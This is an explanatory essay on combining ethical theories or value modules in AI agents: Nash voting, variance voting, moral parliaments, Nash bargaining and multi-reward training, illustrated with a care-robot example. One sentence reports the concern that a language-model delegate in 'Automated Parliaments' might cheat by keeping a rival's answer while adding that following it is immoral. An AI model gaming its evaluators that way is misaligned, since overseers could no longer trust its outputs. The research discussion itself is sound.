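In the method that Ecoffet and Lehman call *Nash voting*, each module controls how it spends its budget. At every step it votes for or against each available action, with votes of any size. The aggregator multiplies the votes by the credences, adds them up, takes the action with the highest total and deducts an amount from each module's budget based on the size of its votes. If a module tries to overspend, the aggregator shrinks its votes to fit the remaining budget, and the module has nothing left until the episode ends. In the main experiments the amount deducted for a vote equaled its size. Deducting the square of the size, which economists generally prefer, made training less stable.

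The modules are neural networks that learn how to vote by trial and error. They all train at the same time, and each is rewarded only with the score its own value gives. Training aims at a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of voting strategies in which no module could do better by changing its strategy alone. Multiplying Health's scores by ten has no effect, because the same votes still serve Health best.

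Suppose the refused-medicine case is the care robot's only decision and each module can cast one vote. Autonomy votes for R, and its vote is worth 0.45 after weighting. If Honesty votes for P (0.20) and Health votes against R (−0.35), R drops to 0.10 and P wins. No module can get a better result by changing only its own vote, so this is an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, Health and Honesty both vote for T, which beats R by 0.55 to 0.45. Honesty ranks P higher than T, but if it moves its vote to P, R wins. The scores and credences don't determine which of these outcomes the robot will learn.

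### Tactical voting on the trolley tracks

Ecoffet and Lehman tested their methods in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, with the number of people on the main track, X, varying from 1 to 10. In the classic version, the theories score the two choices as they did in the test of the weighted sum:

| Theory | Divert the trolley (hits 1) | Do nothing (hits X) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
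| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

If X is 1, utilitarianism ranks the two options equally, so deontology should determine the choice. As X grows, less credence in utilitarianism should be needed to justify diverting the trolley. Under Nash voting, X made no difference. The theory with the higher credence always determined the choice, so an agent with 51% credence in deontology would let the trolley hit ten people.

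The agent did somewhat better when each episode contained two trolley problems and a single vote budget for both. During the first problem, the modules had no information about how many people the second would involve. When little was at stake in the first, saving votes for the second, which would probably matter more, was the better strategy, and the agent's first choice began to depend on X.

The double trolley problem adds a compromise, which is to divert the trolley towards two people. The agent can also push a large man onto the tracks, which stops the trolley but harms him.

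| Theory | Push (hits the man) | Divert (hits 2) | Do nothing (hits X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When X is more than 2, diverting is the second-best option under both theories and avoids the worst option under each. Nash voting never chose it, apart from small artefacts of training. The agent instead pushed the man or did nothing, depending on which theory had the higher credence.

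Both failures come from *tactical voting*, in which a module votes to get its best result instead of voting to reflect its scores. Unused votes are worthless after the last decision, so a module that barely prefers one option casts as many votes for it as a module with everything at stake. The module with the higher credence also has no reason to support a compromise, because it can win outright.

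Ecoffet and Lehman checked this explanation by making the opponent harder to predict. During training, they randomly assigned each module to utilitarianism, deontology or an artificial variant of deontology that scored pushing at −1 and diverting at −4. Modules no longer faced a known opponent that they could reliably beat, and when utilitarianism later faced ordinary deontology, the agent sometimes diverted the trolley. They also warn, without having tested it, that a module might steer the agent into situations where its rivals have a lot to lose, so that those rivals use up their budgets.

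These results show the direction of each effect better than its size. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once, for 10 million steps. Where training didn't settle, they published the plot they judged closest to the equilibrium. When they combined the double trolley problem with a budget shared across two rounds, Nash voting never settled, and it is unclear whether that case has a stable equilibrium.

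### Reading the votes off the scores

People can hide their preferences from a vote counter, but a module's Q-values are there for the aggregator to read. *Variance voting* makes use of this by computing the votes directly from the scores, so that a slight preference produces a slight vote. To keep modules with large units from dominating, it divides each module's scores by their typical spread:

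$$V(x,a) = \sum_i \frac{C_i}{\sigma_i}\,\bigl[Q_i(x,a) - m_i(x)\bigr]$$

Here *V(x,a)* is the total vote for action *a* in situation *x*, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. *C<sub>i</sub>* is the credence in theory *i*, *m<sub>i</sub>(x)* is the average of its Q-values over the available actions, and *σ<sub>i</sub>* is the spread. (Ecoffet and Lehman also add a tiny constant to the variance, which prevents division by zero when a theory is always indifferent.) The square of the spread is

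$$\sigma_i^2 = \mathrm{mean}_x\,\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_a\,Q_i(x,a)\bigr]$$

This is the variance of the theory's scores across the actions in one situation, averaged over the situations that the agent encounters.

For the care robot, treat the refused medicine as a typical situation and take the spreads from it alone. Health's scores of 10, 6 and 0 have a mean of 5.33 and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 4.11. Its weighted vote for T is therefore 0.35 × (10 − 5.33) / 4.11, or about 0.40. The other votes follow in the same way, with standard deviations of 4.08 for Autonomy and 2.94 for Honesty:

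| Module | T | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.40 | 0.06 | −0.45 |
| Autonomy | −0.55 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Honesty | 0.07 | 0.20 | −0.27 |
| Total (before rounding) | −0.09 | 0.26 | −0.17 |

The robot tries persuasion again. If Health scores the options on a scale of 0 to 100, its distances from the mean and its standard deviation both grow tenfold, so every number in the table stays the same.

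Variance voting handled both trolley problems well. In the classic version, the agent needed less credence in utilitarianism to divert the trolley as X rose. In the double version, it diverted when its credences in the two theories were fairly close. For example, with five people on the main track, the two theories' scores happen to have the same variance. If that choice is calculated on its own, diverting wins whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%.

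Averaging over situations is essential because, when there are only two options, dividing by the spread in that one decision makes every theory's preference equally strong. The higher credence then wins whatever the stakes, as in Nash voting. With three options, a little information about stakes remains. If the patient refuses a vital heart drug and Health scores T at 30, a robot that uses only the spread in that decision still picks P, by 0.04 to 0.00. A robot that divides by the spread in its ordinary cases picks T by a wide margin.

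Variance voting can be seen as Nash voting without tactical voting. Ecoffet and Lehman suppose that a module may only shift and stretch its scores before it submits them as votes, and that each vote uses an amount of the module's budget equal to the vote squared. Shifting the scores doesn't affect the outcome, so the module picks the shift that uses the least budget, which centres the scores on their mean. It then stretches them until it has used its whole budget. With equal budgets, all modules have the same average variance. The derivation assumes that the votes don't affect which situations the agent meets, which is rarely true of a real agent.

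Once training has settled, the spreads are fixed and variance voting is a weighted sum with weights *C<sub>i</sub>*/*σ<sub>i</sub>*, so it satisfies the Pareto condition. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting does not, though they have no proof. The modules also need Sarsa, for the same reason as in Q-decomposition. In another trolley world, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can reach the large man. It often lied and then failed to push him when trained with Q-learning, but almost never did so with Sarsa. Lying without pushing him is worse than doing nothing according to deontology and no better according to utilitarianism.

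In both methods, the networks receive the credences as an input and train on many different mixtures of them, so designers can change the credences later without retraining the agent.

### Why equalise the variance?

Dividing by the standard deviation is routine in statistics. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) make the philosophical case for using it to share out influence fairly. They look for a method that gives two theories with the same credence the same influence over decisions.

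A more obvious method is to equalise the range by setting every theory's best option to 1 and its worst to 0. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed this within each decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object with the case of Sophie, who can save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. If the ranges are equal across all possible decisions, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as that outcome is on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must let her family die. The range depends only on a theory's two most extreme options, while the variance depends on all of them. A theory that puts nearly every option at one extreme or the other has a large variance for its range, so it has less influence when the variance is equalised than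 when the range is.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two more formal arguments. One begins with a theory that gives every option the same score and so has no influence on any decision. Any other theory's influence can then be measured by its distance from such indifference. With two options, each theory's scores can be plotted as a point, with option A on one axis and option B on the other, and the indifferent theories form the diagonal. The straight-line distance from a point to the diagonal is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, and the same holds for any number of options. Theories at equal distances therefore have equal variance. Other measures of distance lead to other rules, including the equal-range rule, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right one.

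The other argument is based on voting power. Suppose an agent raises its credence in one theory by a tiny amount. This improves its decisions, by that theory's own scores, only if it tips a close choice between two options. The chance of that is proportional to the gap between the theory's scores for the two options, and so is the gain if it happens. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and the average squared gap over all pairs of options is proportional to the variance of the scores. So if theories have equal variance, a small increase in credence produces the same expected gain for each. If only the chance of tipping a decision matters, the same reasoning supports equalising the average gap instead.

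Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also argue against normalising each decision separately, because that can make an agent's choices circular. Suppose three theories have credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first ranks C above B above A, the second A above C above B, and the third B above A above C. When only two options are available, normalising gives each theory's preference the same strength before it is weighted by credence. B then beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by the same margin, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4. Their own method avoids this by averaging over all the decisions an agent might face. They suggest, more tentatively, that it could also balance values that have no common measure, such as human welfare and the environment. That is closer to the care robot's problem than a choice between complete ethical theories.

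### An option that nobody wants

The third trolley experiment exposed a weakness of variance voting. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the classic version:

| Theory | Divert (hits 1) | Do nothing (hits X) | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Neither theory ever favours doomsday, and the agent never chose it, but in many cases where the agent had previously diverted the trolley, it now did nothing. Adding doomsday greatly increases the spread of the utilitarian scores, making the difference between one victim and ten small by comparison, while the spread of the deontological scores grows much less. If the dilemma is treated as a single choice, with X evenly distributed from 1 to 10, then diverting the trolley when ten people are on the track requires a credence in utilitarianism of 37% without the doomsday action and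 78% with it.

This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Arrow's theorem implies that no voting rule of this kind avoids all such problems. Deleting options that all theories reject would fix this case, but adding a third theory that favoured doomsday, even one with a tiny credence, would put doomsday back among the options. Nash voting was unaffected because its modules don't waste votes on an action that can't win.

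Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that duplicate options cause a similar problem. If the care robot can tell the family by phone or by letter, and every module gives both the same scores, the list of options contains T twice and all the spreads change. In this example the shift is too small to alter the decision, but the number of ways to do the same thing shouldn't matter at all.

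The averaging can also keep the agent from settling on a policy. The spreads depend on which situations the agent visits, and those depend on its choices. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case with two branches, where taking either one changes the spreads so that the other wins the next vote. The agent alternates between them for as long as training continues. A policy that took each branch half the time would be stable, but their algorithm always picks a single action. This problem did not occur in any of their trolley experiments.

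### Does every value have the same amount at stake?

Equalising the variance means judging that the stakes are, on average, the same for every value. In the care robot, the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of the original scores, with weights of 0.32 for Health, 0.42 for Autonomy and 0.26 for Honesty. Honesty's weight is higher than its credence of 0.20 because its scores vary less. This correction is sensible if Honesty's designer was just reluctant to give extreme scores, but it gives Honesty too much weight if less really is at stake for honesty than for health in the robot's decisions.

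Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put this objection in terms of fairness. On their account of it, one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so a theory on which little is at stake should count for little. They disagree among themselves about whether equal variance shows how theories really compare, but they reply that the method is useful even if it doesn't. Suppose someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism but has a tiny credence in a theory on which no lie is justified unless it does as much good as saving 10<sup>100</sup> lives. If both theories value a life equally, the second will outweigh utilitarianism and rule out lying even to save billions of people. Giving the theories equal voting power protects the agent from this kind of fanaticism. And if there is no fact about how two theories' units compare, the agent still has to act, so it needs some scale that favours neither.

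The reply is convincing when nobody knows how the stakes compare, but it doesn't justify ignoring that knowledge when a designer has it. Ecoffet and Lehman mention that designers could instead ask human experts for comparable scores, or infer a common scale from the actions the experts recommend in a range of dilemmas.

Gustafsson argues that refusing to compare stakes can leave an agent worse off by the standards of every theory it takes seriously. Suppose an agent is evenly split between two theories and expects a new argument to raise its credence in one of them to 0.6, but doesn't yet know which. It will then choose between a risky option, worth 5 by the favoured theory's scores and 1 by the other's, and a safe option worth 4 by both. If the agent normalises each decision separately, it follows the more credible theory and takes the risk. Seen from the start, this policy has a 60% chance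 of yielding 5 and a 40% chance of yielding 1 by each theory's scores, an average of 3.4, while always choosing the safe option yields 4 by both.

The averaged version avoids this trap. The theories have the same average variance over the two possible choices, so the agent weighs a gain of 1 for the likelier theory against a loss of 3 for the other and chooses the safe option. But Gustafsson objects that what an agent should do now can't depend on options it can no longer reach. Averaging over every conceivable option instead makes the variance undefined for theories with no upper or lower limit on value, such as total utilitarianism. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid this by weighting each option by the probability the agent originally gave to facing it, which Gustafsson regards as ad hoc. The objection is less serious for an engineer, because a care robot has a limited range of tasks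 and the situations it meets in training are a reasonable basis for measuring what is normally at stake.

### Beyond trolley problems

Ecoffet and Lehman called for tests in richer environments, such as video games with added moral scores. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark now provides a suitable environment. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes it as a set of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenarios and labels for choices that involve deception, killing or power-seeking. However, there seems to be no published test of Nash voting or variance voting at that scale. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) combined language models trained on different ethical theories, but it used expected choiceworthiness, not voting, and left out moral dilemmas.

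The idea of equal variance has also become popular in language model training. A common method called GRPO generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When there are several rewards, GRPO normally adds them up before making this comparison, so the reward with the largest spread dominates. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example in which one of three rewards has a variance equal to 91% of the total that sets the size of the updates.

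Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, divide each reward by its own spread within the group before adding them, and prove that changing a reward's unit then does not affect how the method ranks the answers. They trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With the plain sum, a Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. With equalised rewards, the model improved slightly on both measures. A separate language model that judged overall quality preferred the translations trained this way to the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for the plain sum. Two other models showed the same pattern.

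*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* shows that the technique is now a one-line setting in TRL, a software library for training language models. But these methods measure the spread separately for each prompt, which removes information about which prompts have more at stake. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a planner for self-driving cars, similarly warns that dividing by the spread can distort what the system learns when the size of a reward expresses its priority. For example, a group of candidate routes that includes a collision is likely to have a large spread, and dividing by it weakens what the system learns from the collision.

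Equal variance also doesn't guarantee equal influence when modules tend to agree. In the care robot, the scores of Health and Honesty have a correlation of 0.77, and R is penalized twice because both modules score it low. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, tried to correct for this overlap by separating the rewards into uncorrelated parts before weighting them. They note that this correction is right only under one interpretation of the weights. If Health and Honesty score R low for different reasons, both low scores should arguably count in full.

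The correction can also backfire. When two rewards are highly correlated, it can turn the smaller weight negative, so the model learns to do badly on that reward. This happened in a mathematics task with weights of 1.0 for accuracy and 0.3 for correct formatting, where the formatting reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. In a separate task that involved calling software tools, training rewards were about 4% higher with the correction when there were three or four rewards, but accuracy on new examples was no better with three and slightly worse with four.

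## Bargaining between delegates: the moral parliament

Modules that only compete for votes, as in Nash voting, can't make agreements, and a module with most of the credence has no reason to compromise. In *Moral uncertainty* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a way for modules to negotiate, which he developed with Toby Ord. Each ethical theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain for one another's support on various issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

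Bostrom's example is someone with 90% credence in egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interests, and 10% in total utilitarianism, the view that they should maximise the total amount of happiness. The ten utilitarian delegates can't win a vote alone, but they can support the egoists on everything that matters little to utilitarianism in return for something important. The person might then give part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom described the model as a metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right.

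### Why the delegates believe in a lottery

Under ordinary majority voting, the egoists would win every vote and have no reason to offer the utilitarians anything. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord call the imagined rule *proportional chances voting* in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021).

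A case with two issues shows what the trick does. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019), Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to work against human extinction or to local homeless people. Utilitarianism cares mostly about the money and common-sense morality mostly about the killing:

| Jenny's choices | Utilitarianism | Common sense |
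|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | 10 |

Suppose utilitarianism has 60 of the 100 delegates. Under majority rule, its delegates win both votes and score 10, so they turn down a deal worth 9. If they believe the lottery will decide each vote, they expect to win each only 60% of the time, so without a deal utilitarianism scores 2 on average and common sense scores −2. Both do better if the utilitarians vote against the killing and the common-sense delegates vote for the extinction work, because each theory then scores 9.

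The same belief changes the care robot's decision. Health has 35 of the 100 delegates, Autonomy has 45 and Honesty has 20. If they all vote for their favourites, they expect average scores of 4.7 for Health, 5.5 for Autonomy and 4.15 for Honesty. Suppose Health's delegates and 29 of Autonomy's agree to switch to persuasion (P). The delegates then believe P has an 84% chance of winning and silence (R) has a 16% chance, which raises the expected scores to 5.0 for Health, 5.8 for Autonomy and 6.9 for Honesty. All three modules therefore prefer the deal, and P wins the actual vote.

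The deal leaves Autonomy worse off. Without it, R would have won with 45 votes, giving Autonomy a score of 10. Autonomy now gets 5, less than even the 5.5 it expected from the lottery, because its 16 remaining votes for R could not win. Newberry and Ord observe that members of a real parliament would eventually see through the deception, but that someone imagining a parliament can assume its members do not. An engineer may not be able to assume this, because modules that learn from experience, like Ecoffet and Lehman's neural networks, would probably discover that the largest bloc always wins.

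### Small minorities and extreme theories

Proportional chances give even a few delegates something to bargain with. In another of Newberry and Ord's examples, Kira is choosing her dinner. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare and favours the pork pie, 30% in one that also counts other vertebrates and favours linguine with clams, 10% in one that counts all animals and allows only the lentil curry, and 20% in a rule against pork. The theory with the highest credence recommends the pie, while the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it, while most object to the pork and the ten delegates for the all-animals theory object to the clams. They base this on their judgement of how the bargaining would probably go, not on a calculation.

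Extreme theories can't dominate the parliament as they can a weighted sum, because a theory's number of delegates depends only on its credence, not on how high the stakes are by its own scores. Its delegates can only choose where to use their influence. However, a small theory has more to bargain with if the rest of the parliament finds its favourite option abhorrent. If one delegate in a thousand wants to shut down the internet for good, the others believe there is a 0.1% chance of this happening, and they will offer concessions to prevent it.

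Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament is better at finding compromises than a weighted sum. Suppose one theory scores three options at 10, 4 and 0, and another scores them at 0, 4 and 10. The sum never picks the middle option, whatever the credences and units, yet many people would prefer it to an option that one theory scores at 0. But the voting rule they recommend, a lottery, doesn't produce this compromise either. With equal credences, each side's expected score from the lottery is 5, so neither side's delegates would accept a guaranteed 4. They would agree to it only if they disliked risk or could get something in return on another issue.

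### Nash's bargaining solution

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the imagined talks with a formula from economics that John Nash published in 1950. (Nash voting is a different procedure, which borrows only his idea of an equilibrium.) The formula starts from a *disagreement point*, the score that each module would get if the talks failed. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the option with the largest product of gains over that point, with the credences as exponents:

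$$N(a) = \prod_i \bigl[u_i(a) - d_i\bigr]^{C_i}$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>(a)* is module *i*'s score for option *a*, *d<sub>i</sub>* is its score at the disagreement point, and *C<sub>i</sub>* is its credence. Any option that leaves a module below its disagreement score is excluded. The options include lotteries, which each module rates by their expected score.

If the disagreement score is zero for every module in the care robot, telling the family (T) has a product of zero because Autonomy gains nothing from it, and R has a product of zero because Health gains nothing. Only P has a positive product:

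$$6^{0.35} \times 5^{0.45} \times 8^{0.20} \approx 5.85$$

No lottery over the three options does better. Multiplying Health's scores by ten multiplies every product by about 2.2, so the decision stays the same and the modules don't need a common scale. Adding a constant to Health's scores also doesn't change the decision, as long as Health's disagreement score rises by the same amount.

Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. Raising a module's gain from 1 to 2 therefore counts as much as raising it from 5 to 10, which favours options that leave every module with something. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of James, who wants to divide a charity budget between fighting poverty and helping animals. He is torn between a theory on which fighting poverty is far more valuable and one on which helping animals is. If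 every dollar given to a cause does the same amount of good, maximising the weighted sum without logarithms gives the whole budget to one cause, except in a tie. Nash's solution splits the budget in proportion to James's credences when the disagreement point is set at the worst available outcomes.

Many people in James's position feel they should split the money. But the formula rates splitting the same as a lottery that gives the whole budget to one cause, with the credences as the odds, because the expected scores are the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin for the whole sum. They count this against the formula, because its kind of caution is not the kind that made compromise attractive.

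### What happens if the talks fail?

Companies or governments that can't agree go their separate ways, but ethical theories inside one agent have no such fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several disagreement points and find none of them uniquely compelling. In the care robot, the choice can settle the matter:

| If the talks fail | Disagreement scores (Health, Autonomy, Honesty) | Nash solution |
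|---|---|---|
| Every module gets zero | 0, 0, 0 | P |
| Every module gets its worst available score | 0, 0, 1 | P |
| A module picked at random, by credence, decides | 4.7, 5.5, 4.15 | P with 84% probability, R with 16% |
| The robot does nothing | 0, 10, 1 | R |

The third row gives the same deal as the imaginary parliament. P alone is unacceptable there because it gives Autonomy 5, less than the 5.5 it expects from the random pick. In the last row, Autonomy already has its favourite option and will not agree to anything else. If the care home's standing policy were to tell the family, Health would have its favourite option and refuse any change, so the robot would choose T.

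A random pick is arguably the natural starting point, because proportional chances voting would produce it without any trading. A contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion that tried to formalise Bostrom's proposal, made this argument. Another contributor suggested starting from a typical decent life, with some charity, a few white lies and no murder.

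Setting the disagreement point at the worst available scores brings back the problem of the option that nobody wants. If Ecoffet and Lehman's doomsday action sets that point, diverting the trolley away from ten people requires a credence in utilitarianism of about 78%, the same as under variance voting. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would ignore options that some alternative beats on every theory, but this fix has the same weakness as it does under variance voting.

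The disagreement point can even let a theory with almost no credence determine the outcome. Suppose one theory has 99% credence and scores two options at 1 and 0, while a second theory has 1% and scores them at 0 and 1. If failed talks would leave the first theory at −1,000 and the second at 0, Nash's solution is the second theory's preferred option, because the first theory's delegate has so much to lose that it will accept almost any terms. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the method is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than the weighted sum, but not immune.

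### One decision at a time

When there are only two options, the delegates have nothing to trade. If the disagreement point is each delegate's worst score, Nash's solution is then always a lottery with the credences as the odds, whatever the stakes. For example, if the care robot's patient has no family, the robot tries persuasion with a probability of 55% and stays silent with a probability of 45%, however badly the patient needs the medicine.

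Jenny's case shows how much difference this can make. Suppose she has equal credence in the two theories. If she treats her choices as separate problems, she tosses a coin for each, and the result is worth an average of 0 according to both theories. If she treats them as one problem, she lets the two die and funds the extinction work, which is worth 9 according to both. The weighted sum gives the same answer either way, as long as the issues are independent under both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious fault in the bargaining approach, because people have to break their lives into manageable decisions and there is no privileged way to do it.

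Bostrom's parliament has the same difficulty. One contributor to the Polymath discussion imagined a single decision, perhaps on someone's deathbed, in which option A is vastly worse than B under one theory but a tiny bit better under a slightly more probable one. The parliament picks A because the first theory's delegates have nothing to offer in exchange for votes. One proposed remedy was to make the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will come up. Another, which its proposer admitted was ugly, was to add dummy bills that would never take effect, so that the first theory's delegates had something to trade.

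Newberry and Ord describe a dilemma about how much a moral parliament should decide at once. If it decides each question separately, it can end up with a series of decisions that every theory ranks below some other series. Settling a whole lifetime in one session avoids this, but nobody could work out what the parliament would decide. They recommend using common sense about when to convene it. The problem is easier for a care robot than for a human life, because the robot's range of tasks is small enough for the modules to bargain once, before deployment, over a policy for all the situations it is likely to meet.

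Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judge bargaining inferior to at least one version of the weighted sum. They think the best remaining argument for bargaining is that it resists fanaticism.

### Threats and the counting of theories

Bostrom acknowledged that the model had no rule for setting the agenda, and that he and Ord wanted to forbid blackmail but had not fully defined it. The care robot example shows why blackmail is hard to define. Honesty prefers P, but Autonomy won't agree to guarantee P while it expects 5.5 without a deal. Suppose Honesty's 20 delegates threaten to vote for T unless everyone supports P. If they carried out the threat, T would have a 55% chance and R 45%, which would lower Autonomy's expected score to 4.5. P is worth 5 to Autonomy, so it gives in. Health also agrees, since P is worth 6 to it and the lottery 5.5.

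Honesty would lose 0.4 points by carrying out the threat, so the threat's only purpose is to change how the others vote. A rule against blackmail could forbid such votes, but the trades that make the parliament work also consist of delegates voting against their own preferences to influence others. *Metanormative Methods*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, also asks whether theories should be free to extort one another and how a designer could formally prevent it. Nash's formula avoids the problem because the designer fixes the disagreement point and the modules can't make it worse, but the outcome then depends heavily on the designer's choice.

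Newberry and Ord concede that finding a complete set of rules for the parliament may be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government. They also argue that the parliament has an advantage over following the theory with the highest credence. Suppose someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions, and 10% in egoism. Egoism then has the highest credence of any single theory, but 90% of the delegates are still utilitarian and can vote together wherever their versions agree.

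Nash's formula has the same advantage if it uses the credences as exponents. Splitting Autonomy into two identical modules with credences of 0.20 and 0.25 changes nothing, because multiplying their factors adds the exponents back to 0.45. Some participants in the Polymath discussion considered giving theories equal exponents when the disagreement point is a random pick, since that point already reflects the credences. But with equal exponents, splitting Autonomy in two would raise the probability of R from about 15% to 17.5%.

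### When the modules make different predictions

So far the modules have differed only in their values. If they also make different predictions, a bargain can include a bet. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. An even split is worth 20 to each. A policy that gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green is worth 27 to each, by their own estimates.

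A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their scores can't follow this policy. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If it is below one third, Bob does, and between those values they share it. This does not contradict Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. With different beliefs, a policy is Pareto optimal (no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another) only if the weights change over time:

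$$w_j(t) \propto w_j \times P_j(\text{observations up to } t)$$

Here *w<sub>j</sub>* is party *j*'s initial weight and *P<sub>j</sub>* is the probability that party *j* gave to what the robot has observed since, given the robot's actions. The robot also uses each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that party. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing a red cake shifts the weights to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. The calculation resembles ordinary updating of beliefs on evidence, but it changes how much weight the robot gives each party's interests.

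In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) had derived the result while thinking of countries that might share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build rival ones. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) also built a simple agent of this kind and observed it settling bets between its two owners.

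For a committee of values, the result mainly shows a problem to avoid. Suppose Health assigns an 80% chance to the patient being ill by morning, and Autonomy assigns 20%. If the patient does fall ill, Health's weight falls from 0.35 to 0.28 and Autonomy's from 0.45 to 0.09, before rescaling. Health now counts about three times as much as Autonomy, although nothing has happened to make the patient's wishes less important. These shifts compound, so after ten observations as lopsided as the red cake, the ratio would be about 3.5 billion to 1. Two owners may knowingly accept such a bet, but a designer who wants credences to represent the importance of values should give all the modules the same predictions, so that the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

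### Attempts to build a parliament

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, designed a parliament of language models for answering moral questions. Its delegates represent deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and each has three parts: a generator that writes answers, a modifier that revises them and an evaluator that scores them. The procedure, *Simultaneous Modification*, has four steps:

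1. Each generator answers the question from the standpoint of its own theory.
2. Each answer goes to the next delegate, whose modifier revises it to fit that delegate's theory while trying to keep it acceptable to the others.
3. The answers keep moving round the circle until every other delegate has revised each one.
4. All the evaluators score each final answer from 0 to 1, and the answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins.

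In one illustration, twenty people are stranded on an island with little food. The deontologist proposes equal shares. The utilitarian changes this to shares proportional to the calories people say they need, and the virtue ethicist adds that nobody should lie about their needs. The modifiers would learn by reinforcement, with rewards for satisfying their own theory and for the total score. A modifier would also earn a bonus for producing the leading answer, but only if its own theory rated that answer highly enough, so it couldn't succeed just by satisfying the other theories.

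The delegates negotiate through the revisions, and the last step is a weighted sum. They don't trade support across issues, and the procedure has no disagreement point. Ouwerx and colleagues also worried that a modifier might cheat, for example by keeping a rival's answer but adding that it would be immoral to follow it.

They tested only the evaluators. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 examples with scores that people had chosen for each theory, then asked them to score 20 new answers. The total squared errors were 2.98, 3.39 and 3.78, respectively. When the same models gave one overall score per answer, without the examples, the errors were 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6. The errors with the first method were 57.3% lower on average.

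This comparison provides little evidence about parliaments. The baseline had to match three different target scores with one number. For an answer that rejected even harmless lies, the targets were 1 for deontology, 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics, and the best possible single number, 0.63, has a total squared error of 0.45. The baseline also lacked the 40 examples, so the comparison can't separate their effect from the effect of scoring each theory individually. The comparison didn't use the generators and modifiers, which were supposed to do the bargaining.

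Rethink Priorities released a working Moral Parliament Tool in 2024 for donors who are unsure about ethics. It calculates results from formulas instead of having language models negotiate. Users choose how many delegates each worldview gets. The tool describes each worldview by how much weight it gives to considerations such as different species, future people, justice and risk. It then scores 19 hypothetical charitable projects under each worldview and divides a budget using the method the user selects.

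Rethink Priorities used its tool to compare ways of dividing a budget in a parliament modelled on a 2019 survey of the effective altruism movement, in which about two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of some kind. Following the most popular worldview sent the money to projects against global catastrophes. The weighted sum favoured shrimp welfare and AI risk, and ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Nash bargaining and a "moral marketplace", in which each worldview spends its own share of the budget, spread the money most widely. Some of this spreading comes from the tool's assumption that each extra dollar given to a project does less good than the one before, which makes even a single worldview divide its money.

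Results under bargaining also still depended on uncertain facts. The Cassandra Fund, a hypothetical project that campaigns for laws against threats to human survival, did poorly under the weighted sum, Nash bargaining and approval voting, in which delegates support every allocation they find acceptable. When Rethink Priorities assumed the fund's possible benefits were ten times larger, the fund became a favourite under the weighted sum and Nash bargaining but not under approval voting.

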